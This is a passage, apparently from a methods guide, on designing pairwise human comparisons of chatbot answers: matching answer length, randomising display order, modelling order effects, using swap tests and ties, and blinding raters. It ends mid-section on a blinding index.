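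Generating several pairs of answers for each prompt makes the win rate more precise, though adding prompts helps more. Suppose the fine-tuned model's chance of winning averages 60% but varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 prompts, one pair per prompt and one vote per pair, the standard error of the win rate is 6.9 points. Generating eight pairs per prompt, still with one vote each, reduces it to 3.6 points. Spreading the same 400 votes over 400 prompts would reduce it to 2.4 points.

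Both models should also write the same number of answers. Cho and colleagues generated five answers in each style for every opening message but compared all five with a single neutral answer, so an unusually poor neutral answer counted several times.

### Asking for a number of words

Identical settings still let answer length vary, so some teams control it directly. The simplest way is to ask both models for the same number of words. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) recommends stating an exact number and making clear that it applies to the answer. Asking for a number of paragraphs or a minimum length works less well, because a paragraph can be any length and a minimum sets no upper bound. The recommended lengths, from 10 to 50 words, are much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

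Models follow length requests only approximately. *BeLLMan* (2025) had several models summarise 100 research papers at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the target, and adding the word "exactly" brought Google's Gemma-3 closer. Errors tend to grow with length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small open models and found that they misjudged the length of their own text by more as it got longer. One of them, a Llama model, counted words more accurately than tokens and also followed word targets more closely than token targets.

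*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes having the model write a countdown into its answer so that it doesn't have to track the length internally. In a blinded comparison, software would need to remove the countdown before raters saw the answer, and they might still notice if counting had made the prose stilted.

The team should count the words in each answer, however the request was worded. If one model keeps to 200 words and the other writes 260, the request has reduced the difference in length but not removed it.

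### Keeping the closest match

A team can also generate several answers and keep the ones closest in length. Yang and colleagues, for example, regenerated legal answers until one came within 5% of its target length. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a 300-word answer, and the baseline's five attempts have 170, 190, 210, 240 and 290 words. The team would show raters the 290-word attempt alongside the 300-word answer.

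This leaves the instructions unchanged, but the 290-word answer is not typical of the baseline. It may be longer because it happens to include an extra point or repeat itself. The fine-tuned model's answer, by contrast, is its first attempt. It is fairer to generate five answers from each model and keep the pair closest in length out of the 25 possible pairs, so that both models go through the same selection. Even then, the comparison uses answers that one or both models would seldom produce.

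With only one answer from each model, the team can instead restrict the analysis to pairs of similar length, but this makes the estimate less precise. If 120 of the 400 pairs in the running example were within 10% of each other in length, and the fine-tuned model won 55% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 64%. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the original and includes 50%.

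The remaining pairs are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Some will come from prompts that fix the length, such as a request for a limerick, and the team can learn little from these about how the models answer open questions. Others will come from prompts on which the baseline happened to write a lot or the fine-tuned model very little, possibly for reasons that also affected quality. Regression on length would keep all 400 pairs but require assumptions about how length affects the vote.

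### Comparing answers within length bands

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a benchmark that matches answers by length without discarding prompts. They begin with an account of why longer answers win, in which an evaluator's view of an answer's quality depends on the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

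Desirability is the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from offensive language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it from the text's entropy, which roughly measures how varied and unpredictable the text is.

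They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating an answer three times adds words but no information, and the repeated version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for a more detailed answer raised both the entropy and the win rate. The results fit their account, but entropy is a poor measure of usefulness, since an invented opening time can add as much entropy as a real one. If longer answers do win by giving more information, matching lengths removes some of their real usefulness along with any length bias.

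The benchmark, AdapAlpaca, modifies AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges a model's answers against reference answers that GPT-4 also wrote, which average 364 words. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five more reference answers to every prompt, each within a different range of words. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with the reference from the same range, so a 150-word answer is compared with a reference of at most 200 words.

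GPT-4 also compared the new reference answers with the original ones:

| Words requested | Average length in words | Win rate against the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The same model wrote all of these answers, so asking for a different length was enough to move its win rate from 21% to 71%. The lower win rate in the last row suggests that even this judge could penalize an answer for being too long.

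The table also points to a weakness of the benchmark. A model that writes short answers is compared with short references, which are the weakest by GPT-4's own judgment. Models that tend to write answers of different lengths are therefore compared with different references, so their scores are not quite on the same scale. The length bands are also wide enough that a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer count as matched.

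AdapAlpaca uses an automated judge, but Hu and colleagues checked it with 25 people who worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. These participants compared GPT-4's answers under three instructions with both the standard reference answers and the length-matched ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate against the standard reference | Human win rate against the length-matched reference |
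|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Exact matching roughly halved each of the three win rates' distance from 50%. GPT-4 wrote all the answers here, so matching should have brought the rates close to 50% if only length mattered. The remaining gap may come from length differences within a band, or from other changes that the instructions made to the answers. Matching had even less effect on concise answers by two other models. Their human win rate rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3 70B and fell from 9.2% to 8.6% for Qwen1.5 72B.

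Hu and colleagues also applied the benchmark to a case much like the running example. Tülu 2 is a family of open models from 2023, and some versions had extra training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the largest model, this training raised the average answer length from 184 to 267 words. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against the standard references and by 7.0 points against the length-matched ones. Most of the gain remained after matching, though the longer answers will sometimes have been compared with a longer and stronger reference than the standard one.

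### What matching changes besides length

Instead of asking for short answers, a team could trim the longer answer in each pair. Cutting it off at a word count leaves the same unfinished endings as a token limit. A careful editor can avoid this, but may drop a useful caveat or improve the answer by removing repetition, so raters judge the editor's work as well as the model's. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that fitting an answer to a set length, as their method does, may change its meaning or quality. Editing both answers is fairer than editing one, but raters then see neither model's original answer.

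Asking for brevity can change more than an answer's length, and different wordings of the request can produce quite different answers. Cho and colleagues told three models to be concise and compared the results with answers to the same messages without that instruction. The concise answers won only 25.6% of comparisons on which answer seemed more expert, and 23.2% on which seemed more helpful. Asking for "efficient" answers also made them shorter, but those won 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness.

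The judge in that study was Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which may have rated answers as less expert because they were short. People might penalize short answers less, although the human raters in Hu and colleagues' study also tended to reject concise answers, even against references from the same length band.

When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%. Telling it only to be expert had almost exactly the same results. For a team that wants short answers of otherwise normal quality, a word count may be safer than a style word such as "concise", because it doesn't call for a change of tone. The model still has to leave things out, and some models may select what to omit better than others.

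Length-matched answers may also differ from what users would receive. If the fine-tuned model normally writes 300 words and the company plans to release it that way, votes on 200-word versions are a poor guide to how users will react. Those votes are more relevant if the product will limit answer length, for example to fit a small panel on a phone screen.

A team with the budget can run the comparison twice on the same prompts, once at each model's natural length and once with both models aiming for the same length. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins 60% of the time at its natural length and 50% when both models aim for 200 words. Raters may have liked the extra length itself, or the useful content it contained. Or the fine-tuning may have made the model worse at writing to a limit, which would lower its matched win rate even if its natural answers had better content.

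## Display order and what randomising it achieves

The software has to put one answer on the left and the other on the right. If this placement changes an answer's chance of winning, there is an order effect. A team can't eliminate order, because a rater has to read one answer before the other. It can only make sure that position doesn't benefit one condition more than the other.

### Why position can sway a vote

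Most people read the left or top answer first and judge the other against it. If the first of two travel plans is clear and complete, a second with similar suggestions may give the rater no reason to switch. Psychologists call this advantage primacy. The answer read last also has an advantage, called recency, because it is fresher in the rater's memory when they vote.

One choice may also take less effort. Copilot Arena, a research tool released in 2024, shows programmers two suggestions for the next lines of their code, one above the other. Tab accepts the top suggestion, and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. In an ordinary coding assistant, Tab accepts the only suggestion, so some users will press it out of habit.

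People may also assume that the top answer is the best one, since search engines and forums usually sort their results. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, asked paid workers to pick the best answers to questions about English usage from Stack Exchange forums. When the page showed two answers in random order, workers chose the second one more often. In another version, each answer had a random score, presented as the number of earlier workers who had chosen it, and the answer with the higher score came first. Workers then chose the top answer 58% of the time. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that workers trusted the ranking.

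With eight answers and no scores, workers favoured those near the top. The direction of the effect therefore changed with the layout, although the workers and the kind of text stayed the same. A team can't assume that an order effect measured with one layout will run in the same direction with another.

### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model with a term for order. In sport the same term represents home advantage, and in chess the advantage of playing White. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of two conditions and *d* is the advantage of being on the left, then

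log-odds that A wins on the left = *a* − *b* + *d*

log-odds that A wins on the right = *a* − *b* − *d*

A negative *d* means the right-hand position helps. If the two conditions are equally strong, the left answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)). This is 53% when *d* is 0.13 and 82% when *d* is 1.52.

The model uses the same *d* for every pair. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) considers this an important limitation because the advantage may differ between strong and weak competitors.

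### How large the effect is

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each of several thousand pairs of chatbot answers. The second answer won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' votes roughly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

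The annotators had also scored each answer for helpfulness before choosing. The second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Order could have influenced these scores too, because the annotators had both answers available when scoring, so the difference doesn't show that the second answers were better.

Most of the overall gap came from slight preferences. The second answer was "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, while stronger preferences were almost equal, at 23.1% and 21.7%. If better models had written more of the second answers, the gap should have been at least as visible among the stronger preferences. The pattern therefore fits an order effect better, though this is indirect evidence. The team could have ruled out the other explanation by randomising the order of each pair.

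*PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, has a similar problem with its human results. The correct answer came second in most questions the human annotators saw, so anyone who often chose the second option may have been answering correctly rather than favouring that position.

In August 2009, Stack Exchange created a natural experiment when it switched from listing answers with equal scores oldest first to listing them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it on Stack Overflow, the network's largest programming forum. Between two answers with equal scores, the older one was up to 30% more likely to receive the vote when it always came first than when the order was random.

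That figure is a relative increase. With 15 answers on the page, the older answer's share was about 45% when it came first and 35% in random order. Since random order puts it first half the time, its share when it came second must have been about 25%. The effect grew with the number of answers, so the figure for 15 is a poor estimate of the effect on a page that shows only two.

The effect in Copilot Arena was much larger. The software assigned the top and bottom positions at random and held back the faster suggestion until both were ready. According to a 2024 post by Arena, 82% of the suggestions users accepted were the top one. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a later figure of 86%, from a study with 11,604 votes. Because the positions were random, the top suggestions were no better on average than the bottom ones, so users' preference for them is an order effect.

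Chi and colleagues examined whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion, which the researchers take as evidence that the choice was not automatic. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took a median of nine seconds, and longer still when the two suggestions were similar. Users who chose the top one showed no such trend. Many of them may have found the top suggestion good enough and accepted it without comparing it closely with the other.

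By contrast, the 2024 paper *PARIKSHA* found almost no order effect. The study covered ten Indian languages, and three native speakers judged each pair of answers. Each model appeared equally often as answer A and answer B, and neither position won noticeably more often. When the researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides swapped, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same on average. The raters could declare a tie and had to explain each choice aloud, which probably made them read both answers.

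The table converts the other results to approximate values of *d*, on the assumption that order explains the whole difference.

| Setting | Result | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers in HelpSteer2 | Second won 41.6%, first won 36.5% | 0.13 towards the second |
| Stack Overflow, 15 answers on the page | 45% when first, about 25% when second | 0.45 towards the first |
| Copilot Arena, 2024 post | Top won 82% | 1.52 towards the top |
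| Copilot Arena, 2025 paper | Top won 86% | 1.82 towards the top |

### Coin flips, exact balance and showing both orders

The simplest way to assign positions is to flip a coin for each pair. In 400 flips, the fine-tuned model's answer lands on the left 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so a split of 210 to 190 is quite ordinary. If the model wins with probability *p*<sub>L</sub> on the left and *p*<sub>R</sub> on the right, its expected win rate with this split is

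(210 × *p*<sub>L</sub> + 190 × *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 400

Suppose the two models are equally good, so the win rate should be 50%. With a small order effect of *d* = 0.13, the model wins 53.2% of the time on the left and 46.8% on the right, and the formula gives 50.2%. With *d* = 1.52, those rates are 82.1% and 17.9%, and the formula gives 51.6%. The uneven split therefore adds 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

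Neither error makes the usual confidence interval misleading. The standard error of 2.5 points for 400 votes already includes chance variation in the coin flips, and the flips favour each condition equally often in the long run.

A team can remove this luck by shuffling 200 "left" labels and 200 "right" labels and assigning one to each prompt, so that the positions balance exactly. With *d* = 1.52, this reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 1.9 points if the team calculates the variation separately for each side. With *d* = 0.13, the gain is negligible.

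The main drawback of exact balancing is the organisation it requires. The team needs its list of prompts in advance, which a website whose visitors write their own prompts doesn't have, and the balance is lost if raters skip some pairs. A team that has used coin flips can get nearly the same benefit afterwards by calculating a chatbot's win rate on each side and averaging the two with equal weight.

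Balancing display order within each rater's work also helps, because raters differ in how much they favour one side. If a rater judges 20 pairs and always picks the right-hand answer, showing the fine-tuned model on the right ten times gives it exactly ten votes. If a coin flip decided each position, it could easily get seven or thirteen.

Showing every pair in both orders requires the most judgments. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) did this with an automated judge, which made 1,000 judgments for 500 pairs. A system won a pair only if the judge preferred it in both orders, and every other result counted as a tie.

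A human rater who sees the same pair again in swapped order may recognise it and repeat the earlier choice to be consistent. If a second rater judges the swapped pair instead, any disagreement may come from taste rather than display order.

Showing both orders also uses votes that could go to new prompts. Suppose again that the fine-tuned model's chance of winning averages 60% and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. Without an order effect, 400 votes on 400 prompts give a standard error of 2.4 points, while two votes on each of 200 prompts give at least 2.6. If the team only wants an accurate win rate, new prompts are the better use of its money. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of how researchers use human raters to evaluate text, also notes that systematically varying the order is expensive and considers simple randomisation sufficient.

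That review also warns about practice and fatigue over a long series of tasks. In a pairwise study, they affect both conditions alike because every task contains one answer from each, but tired raters may rely more on position. Shuffling the prompts separately for each rater prevents the same prompts from always coming last.

### What randomising leaves behind

Randomising display order stops position from favouring either condition, but it doesn't stop raters from voting by position. Such votes split evenly between the conditions and pull the win rate towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of language models as judges, points out that a judge that always picks the first text gives every system a score of exactly 50%.

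Suppose the fine-tuned model's true log-odds of winning are 0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 55% without an order effect. With *d* = 1.52, the calculation becomes:

on the left: log-odds 0.2 + 1.52 = 1.72, a win rate of 84.8%

on the right: log-odds 0.2 − 1.52 = −1.32, a win rate of 21.1%

average: (84.8% + 21.1%) / 2 = 52.9%

The model's lead over an even split has shrunk from five points to about three. The model loses more when shown on the right than it gains when shown on the left, because a win rate above 50% has less room to rise than to fall. When coin flips set the order, detecting the smaller lead takes almost three times as many votes as detecting the larger one. Smaller order effects reduce the lead much less.

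| Order effect | Measured win rate when the true rate is 55% | Measured win rate when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.13 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| *d* = 0.45 | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| *d* = 1.52 | 52.9% | 56.0% |

The same thing happened in Copilot Arena. According to Arena, users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions 86.7% of the time when they were on top and 23.4% when they were on the bottom. For Gemini Flash, the rates were 85% and 12.8%. Averaged over both positions, the two models won about 55% and 49% of their comparisons, a six-point gap. Removing the order effect with the formula gives roughly 59% and 48%, an eleven-point gap. These figures are rough because each model faced a mixture of opponents.

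The figures also show that a single value of *d* does not fit every model. It is about 1.53 for Claude and 1.83 for Gemini Flash, so position mattered more for Gemini Flash. If the roughly 10,000 comparisons were spread evenly over the nine models, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Arena reported it as a surprise and had no explanation.

Showing every pair in both orders doesn't prevent the shrinkage either. In the example with log-odds of 0.2, if the two votes are independent, the fine-tuned model wins both times in 17.9% of pairs and loses both times in 12.0%. The other 70.1% are ties if a model must win in both orders to be declared the winner. Counting those ties as half gives 52.9% again. Dropping the ties gives 59.9%, which overstates the lead because an answer has to win twice to count.

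A team can undo the shrinkage by averaging the log-odds from the two positions instead of the win rates. In the example, (1.72 − 1.32) / 2 gives the original 0.2. With many conditions, the team can do the same by including *d* in the Bradley-Terry regression, along with length if it adjusts for that too. Chi and colleagues fitted their main model without an intercept, the constant that would have estimated *d*, so their published strengths are probably closer together than they would have been without the order effect.

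Shrinkage towards 50% doesn't reverse the result for any single pair, since the better answer still wins more than half the time. But it can change the overall result if order matters more for some prompts than for others. Suppose the fine-tuned model's true win rate is 47% on short answers and 55% on long ones, which averages 51%. If display order has no effect on ratings of the short answers but an effect of *d* = 1.52 on the long ones, the measured rates are 47% and 53%. These average 50%, so the fine-tuned model's lead disappears.

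### What a swap test can measure

In a swap test, a rater judges the same pair twice, with the sides reversed the second time. The simplest summary is consistency, the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times. Low consistency may come from an order effect or from noise. A rater who votes at random chooses the same answer twice in half of all pairs, despite having no preference for either side.

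To separate the two, a team has to count the inconsistent pairs by direction. If the two votes are independent, then

chance of choosing the left position both times = *p*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>)

chance of choosing the right position both times = (1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>)*p*<sub>R</sub>

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>, which is how much being on the left raises an answer's chance of winning. Noise adds equally to both lines, so it cancels out. The table shows three examples.

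| Rater and answers | Same answer twice | Left position twice | Right position twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes at random | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Equally good answers, *d* = 0.5 | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| One answer far better (log-odds of 3), *d* = 0.5 | 90% | 7% | 3% |

The first two raters are almost equally consistent, but only the second has an order effect. The third has the same order effect as the second, but consistency rises from 47% to 90% when one answer is clearly better.

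This makes the figure of over 90% in *PARIKSHA* less conclusive than it seems. The 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that wrote poorly in Indian languages, so many pairs were probably easy to judge. Each verdict was also the majority of three votes, which hides much of the individual raters' noise. Answers A and B won nearly equally often, which is better evidence that order had little influence, because each model appeared equally often in both positions.

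Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a swap test with 75 crowd workers. Each worker judged 15 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. Three workers judged each of the 375 pairs. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, compared with about 25% for random choices.

The 20% is the higher of the rates for the two directions. If the lower rate was also close to 20%, the workers were inconsistent but had no order effect. If it was close to zero, nearly all of their inconsistency came from order. Koo and colleagues don't report the lower rate, so their result doesn't show which is true. One of their automated judges, a small 2023 model named Baize, chose the second position both times in 95% of pairs, which noise can't explain.

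Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve automated judges compare each pair of responses in both orders. The judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The difference of 10.8 points is an order effect, and the 4.2% suggests how often the judges would choose each position both times without one.

A team that randomises positions can estimate the average order effect from the share of votes the left answer won, without a swap test. With 400 votes, though, the standard error of that share is 2.5 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2, where the favoured position won about 53% of the decided tasks, would be hard to tell from chance. The team would need about 900 votes for the 95% interval to exclude 50%.

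### Close answers and forced choice

Display order matters most when the two answers are close in quality. With *d* = 0.5, if the answers are equally good, moving one from the right to the left raises its chance of winning from 38% to 62%. If one answer would win 95% of the time without an order effect, the same move raises its chance only from 92% to 97%. HelpSteer2 fits this pattern, since most of the gap between the first and second answers was among slight preferences.

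Forced choice adds to the problem, because raters who see no difference still have to pick an answer. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) presents a model of simple perceptual comparisons in which undecided people have to guess, and their guesses can favour one position. Allowing a third response, "undecided," should separate these guesses from real judgments.

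*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* provides some evidence against this model. It compared the model with one in which people shift the boundary between their two responses instead of guessing, and the shifted boundary fit better in 18 of the 19 sets of biased choices. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, a tie option would reduce the order effect without removing it, because a shifted boundary also affects people who believe they see a difference.

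Experiments with automated judges show similar results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of similar length in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. Adding an "equal" option reduced these reversals in seven of eight settings, but total inconsistency rose in six of the eight, often because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Combining the option with a step in which the judge first analysed the summaries worked better than either change alone.

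If positions are already random, even a tie option that works as intended mainly reduces noise. Suppose raters can't tell the answers apart in 100 of the 400 pairs and always pick the left one in those pairs. If a coin flip decides the order of each pair, the fine-tuned model gets 50 of those votes on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the raters declare ties instead, it gets exactly 50, since each tie counts as half a win.

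A team that allows ties and wants strength scores needs a model with three outcomes. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes two well-known extensions of Bradley-Terry, one by Davidson and one by Rao and Kupper. Each adds a parameter for how likely comparisons are to end in a tie. In Davidson's version, ties are more likely when the two strengths are closer, but the odds of winning rather than losing still depend only on the difference in strength. According to Glickman, David combined ties and order effects in a single model in 1988.

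Allowing ties can also lose information. Wang and colleagues used forced choice because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. The annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score. With a tie option, some annotators might not have looked closely enough to find a preference.

Their annotators had to choose one answer, but could rate it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A team using this scale can count the "slightly better" votes for each position to see how much order influenced close decisions.

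## Hiding from raters which condition wrote an answer

Blinding keeps raters from knowing which condition produced an answer, so they can't favour a condition because of its name. Randomising the display order splits the votes of raters who always pick the left answer evenly between the two conditions, but it doesn't correct for raters who vote for a name, because the name moves with the answer. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the running example would win 55% of unlabelled comparisons, but the screen labels the answers "new version" and "old version", and one rater in ten always picks the new one. The measured win rate is then 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 100% = 59.5%.

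Labels that name the source of an answer can sway raters who trust a famous company, or who work for the developer and hope the new system will win. Some raters may also prefer an answer simply because a person wrote it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Weis and colleagues that points to a bias against medical advice labelled as AI-generated.

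The usual size of such effects is unclear. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians rated answers from three AI systems, first knowing the source and later without knowing it. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. However, the two stages used different clinical questions, and the physicians questioned the systems themselves in the first stage, while researchers obtained the answers in the second. Either difference could have offset an effect of the labels.

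### Who does not know what

Blinding raters to the source of each answer does not blind them to the study's hypothesis. If they know that the fine-tuning was meant to make the model friendlier, they may look for the friendlier answer and favor it.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, kept their hypothesis from raters as well. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate therapists' and chatbots' answers to mental health questions. The invitation described the task as rating different answers and didn't mention AI. Participants rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, yet 74% said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. If raters had known which answers came from chatbots, that preference might have lowered the chatbots' ratings.

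The people who run and analyse a study can also influence its result. Staff may give hints when raters ask questions. Analysts decide which raters to exclude and how to treat unfinished work, and they may unintentionally favour choices that help the new system. Several of Ben Shitrit's co-authors worked for the study's sponsor, so the team gave the analysis to a blinded researcher who had not helped to collect the data. In the running example, the analyst could receive a file with the conditions labelled X and Y, and decide on every exclusion before a colleague reveals which is which.

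### Whether DARC is double-blind

Researchers often call a study "double-blind" without saying which two groups they mean. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for its human evaluation of a method that picks, from several candidate answers, one that different people are likely to rate well. Five raters judged each item, either scoring answers out of ten or choosing between two.

Much of the protocol is careful. Raters saw only the prompt and the answers, with no model names, decoding methods or other metadata. The software displayed every system's formatting in the same way. It randomized the left and right positions for each rater and comparison, and shuffled the order of the items.

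Zou and colleagues explain their use of "double-blind" only by saying that raters did not know which system wrote an answer and that the team had removed all identifiers. Both statements are about blinding the raters. The protocol does not blind staff or analysts, so "single-blind" would be more accurate.

The authors also had some influence over whose ratings counted. About a tenth of the items were quality checks, and for some of these, called gold items, the authors had chosen the correct score or winner in advance. They excluded raters who disagreed with their choices on more than about a fifth of the gold items, and gave the work to someone else. If the gold items included answers from the systems under test, and the authors knew which system wrote each answer, their own preferences could have determined which raters stayed. Someone outside the team could have labelled these items without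 knowing which system wrote them.

One rater's comment also raises doubt about whether raters were blind to the hypothesis. For a question about a US firearms agency, the new method selected a calm, legalistic answer, which the rater praised as "exactly how we want the model to handle sensitive political queries". The rater may have written "we" only because they had absorbed the scoring guide, but an ordinary user would not talk that way.

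*Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, a study of AI summaries of patients' scans, also uses "double-blind" loosely. Its evaluation consisted of giving three physicians summaries labelled A, B and C. Readers would learn more from a plain statement of who did not know what than from the term "double-blind".

### Removing the clues around an answer

Neutral labels work only if the condition each one stands for varies from pair to pair. In the study of scan summaries, each letter stood for one model throughout. No physician judged summaries for more than two patients, but a rater who saw fifty sets could learn that B is usually good and start to favor answers with that label. Labeling answers by their randomly assigned positions prevents this.

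The team also has to remove metadata, such as model names in file names or web addresses. If answers appear as the models write them, raters may recognise the faster model, so the software should wait until both answers are complete before displaying them.

The software should show both answers in the same font and column width, and treat headings, lists and bold text in the same way. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* went further and removed formatting altogether. This hides more clues, but if a model was fine-tuned to organise its answers under clear headings, it also hides part of that training's effect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues standardised length and language style too, so their physicians did not see exactly what a user would have seen. Removing formatting, like matching length, goes beyond blinding because it changes what the study compares.

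Raters should learn which model wrote each answer only after voting. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so the names can't influence that vote, but regular visitors still get practice in recognising each model's style. A study with a fixed group of raters can wait to reveal the names until everyone has finished.

### Clues in the answer itself

The most obvious giveaway is a statement in the answer about who or what wrote it. *MedBot vs RealDoc* compared physicians' answers about rare diseases with those of two models, and four answers from one model contained a statement that an AI had written them. The researchers excluded those answers. Krichevsky and colleagues instead deleted such sentences and kept the rest of each answer. Deleting the sentence is usually better, because it rarely removes anything the user needs, while excluding the answer loses a prompt from the comparison.

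Other clues are harder to delete. A refusal may use a company's standard wording, and many models often open their answers with the same words. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ChatGPT model of the time often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". A rater who uses one of the models every day may recognise its usual phrases. This is more likely if the comparison interrupts a conversation with one of the two models, as on the leaderboard SEAL Showdown.

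Raters can also learn to tell the conditions apart during a study, even when the conditions are unlabeled. If the fine-tuned model's answers are always longer, a rater may decide after ten pairs that the long ones are better and stop reading closely. The rater's later votes then mostly repeat an opinion formed on those early pairs. Giving each rater fewer pairs limits this, and so does mixing in pairs from other models whose answer lengths follow no pattern.

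### How recognisable models are

Sun and colleagues measured how well a classifier could identify which model had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each of several models, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The five chatbots in the first two rows of the table were 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek.

| Texts to tell apart | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
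|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots, full answers | 97.1% | 20% |
| Five chatbots, formatting only | 73.1% | 20% |
| Four small open models, full answers | 96.3% | 25% |
| The same four, told to write at most 100 words | 93.0% | 25% |
| The same four, told to use plain text | 91.4% | 25% |
| Four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model, two ways of sampling tokens | 50.0–59.6% | 50% |

Controlling length or formatting therefore does little to stop software from telling which chatbot wrote an answer. Having another model paraphrase the answers doesn't help much either, since the classifier still matched 91.4% of them to the right one of the five chatbots.

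Fine-tuning alone can give a model a recognisable style. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. This is the most relevant result for a team comparing a fine-tuned model with its baseline. Recognition poses little risk to a study that compares two temperatures of the same model.

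Software no longer needs special training to recognize which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current chatbots a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from eight other developers. A rater working at home could therefore paste an answer into a chatbot and ask which model wrote it.

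The evidence on whether people can identify the source of a text is mixed, and most of it concerns telling a machine from a person. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by language models from news written by people. Participants in the mental health study were not particularly good at telling machine from human either.

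Krichevsky and colleagues found the opposite. Three medically trained evaluators compared answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by physicians to 70 questions about medicines from hospital staff. The team had removed revealing sentences and labelled the answers A and B, but the evaluators still identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. They had several advantages over ordinary raters. They saw both answers side by side, the chatbot's median answer was 186 words long while the physicians' was 77, and they had co-written the paper, so they knew what it was comparing.

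None of these experiments asked people to tell two chatbots apart. In the oncology study, which compared five AI systems, no evaluator reported recognising or suspecting a model's identity. This is weak evidence that the blinding worked, because people may not mention a suspicion unless asked to guess.

### Asking raters to guess

The direct way to test blinding is to show raters some of the pairs again and ask which condition wrote each answer, with "don't know" as an option. The question reveals what the study is about, so it should come after all the voting, as it did in the mental health study.

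Clinical trials have a standard way to summarise such guesses, called Bang's blinding index:

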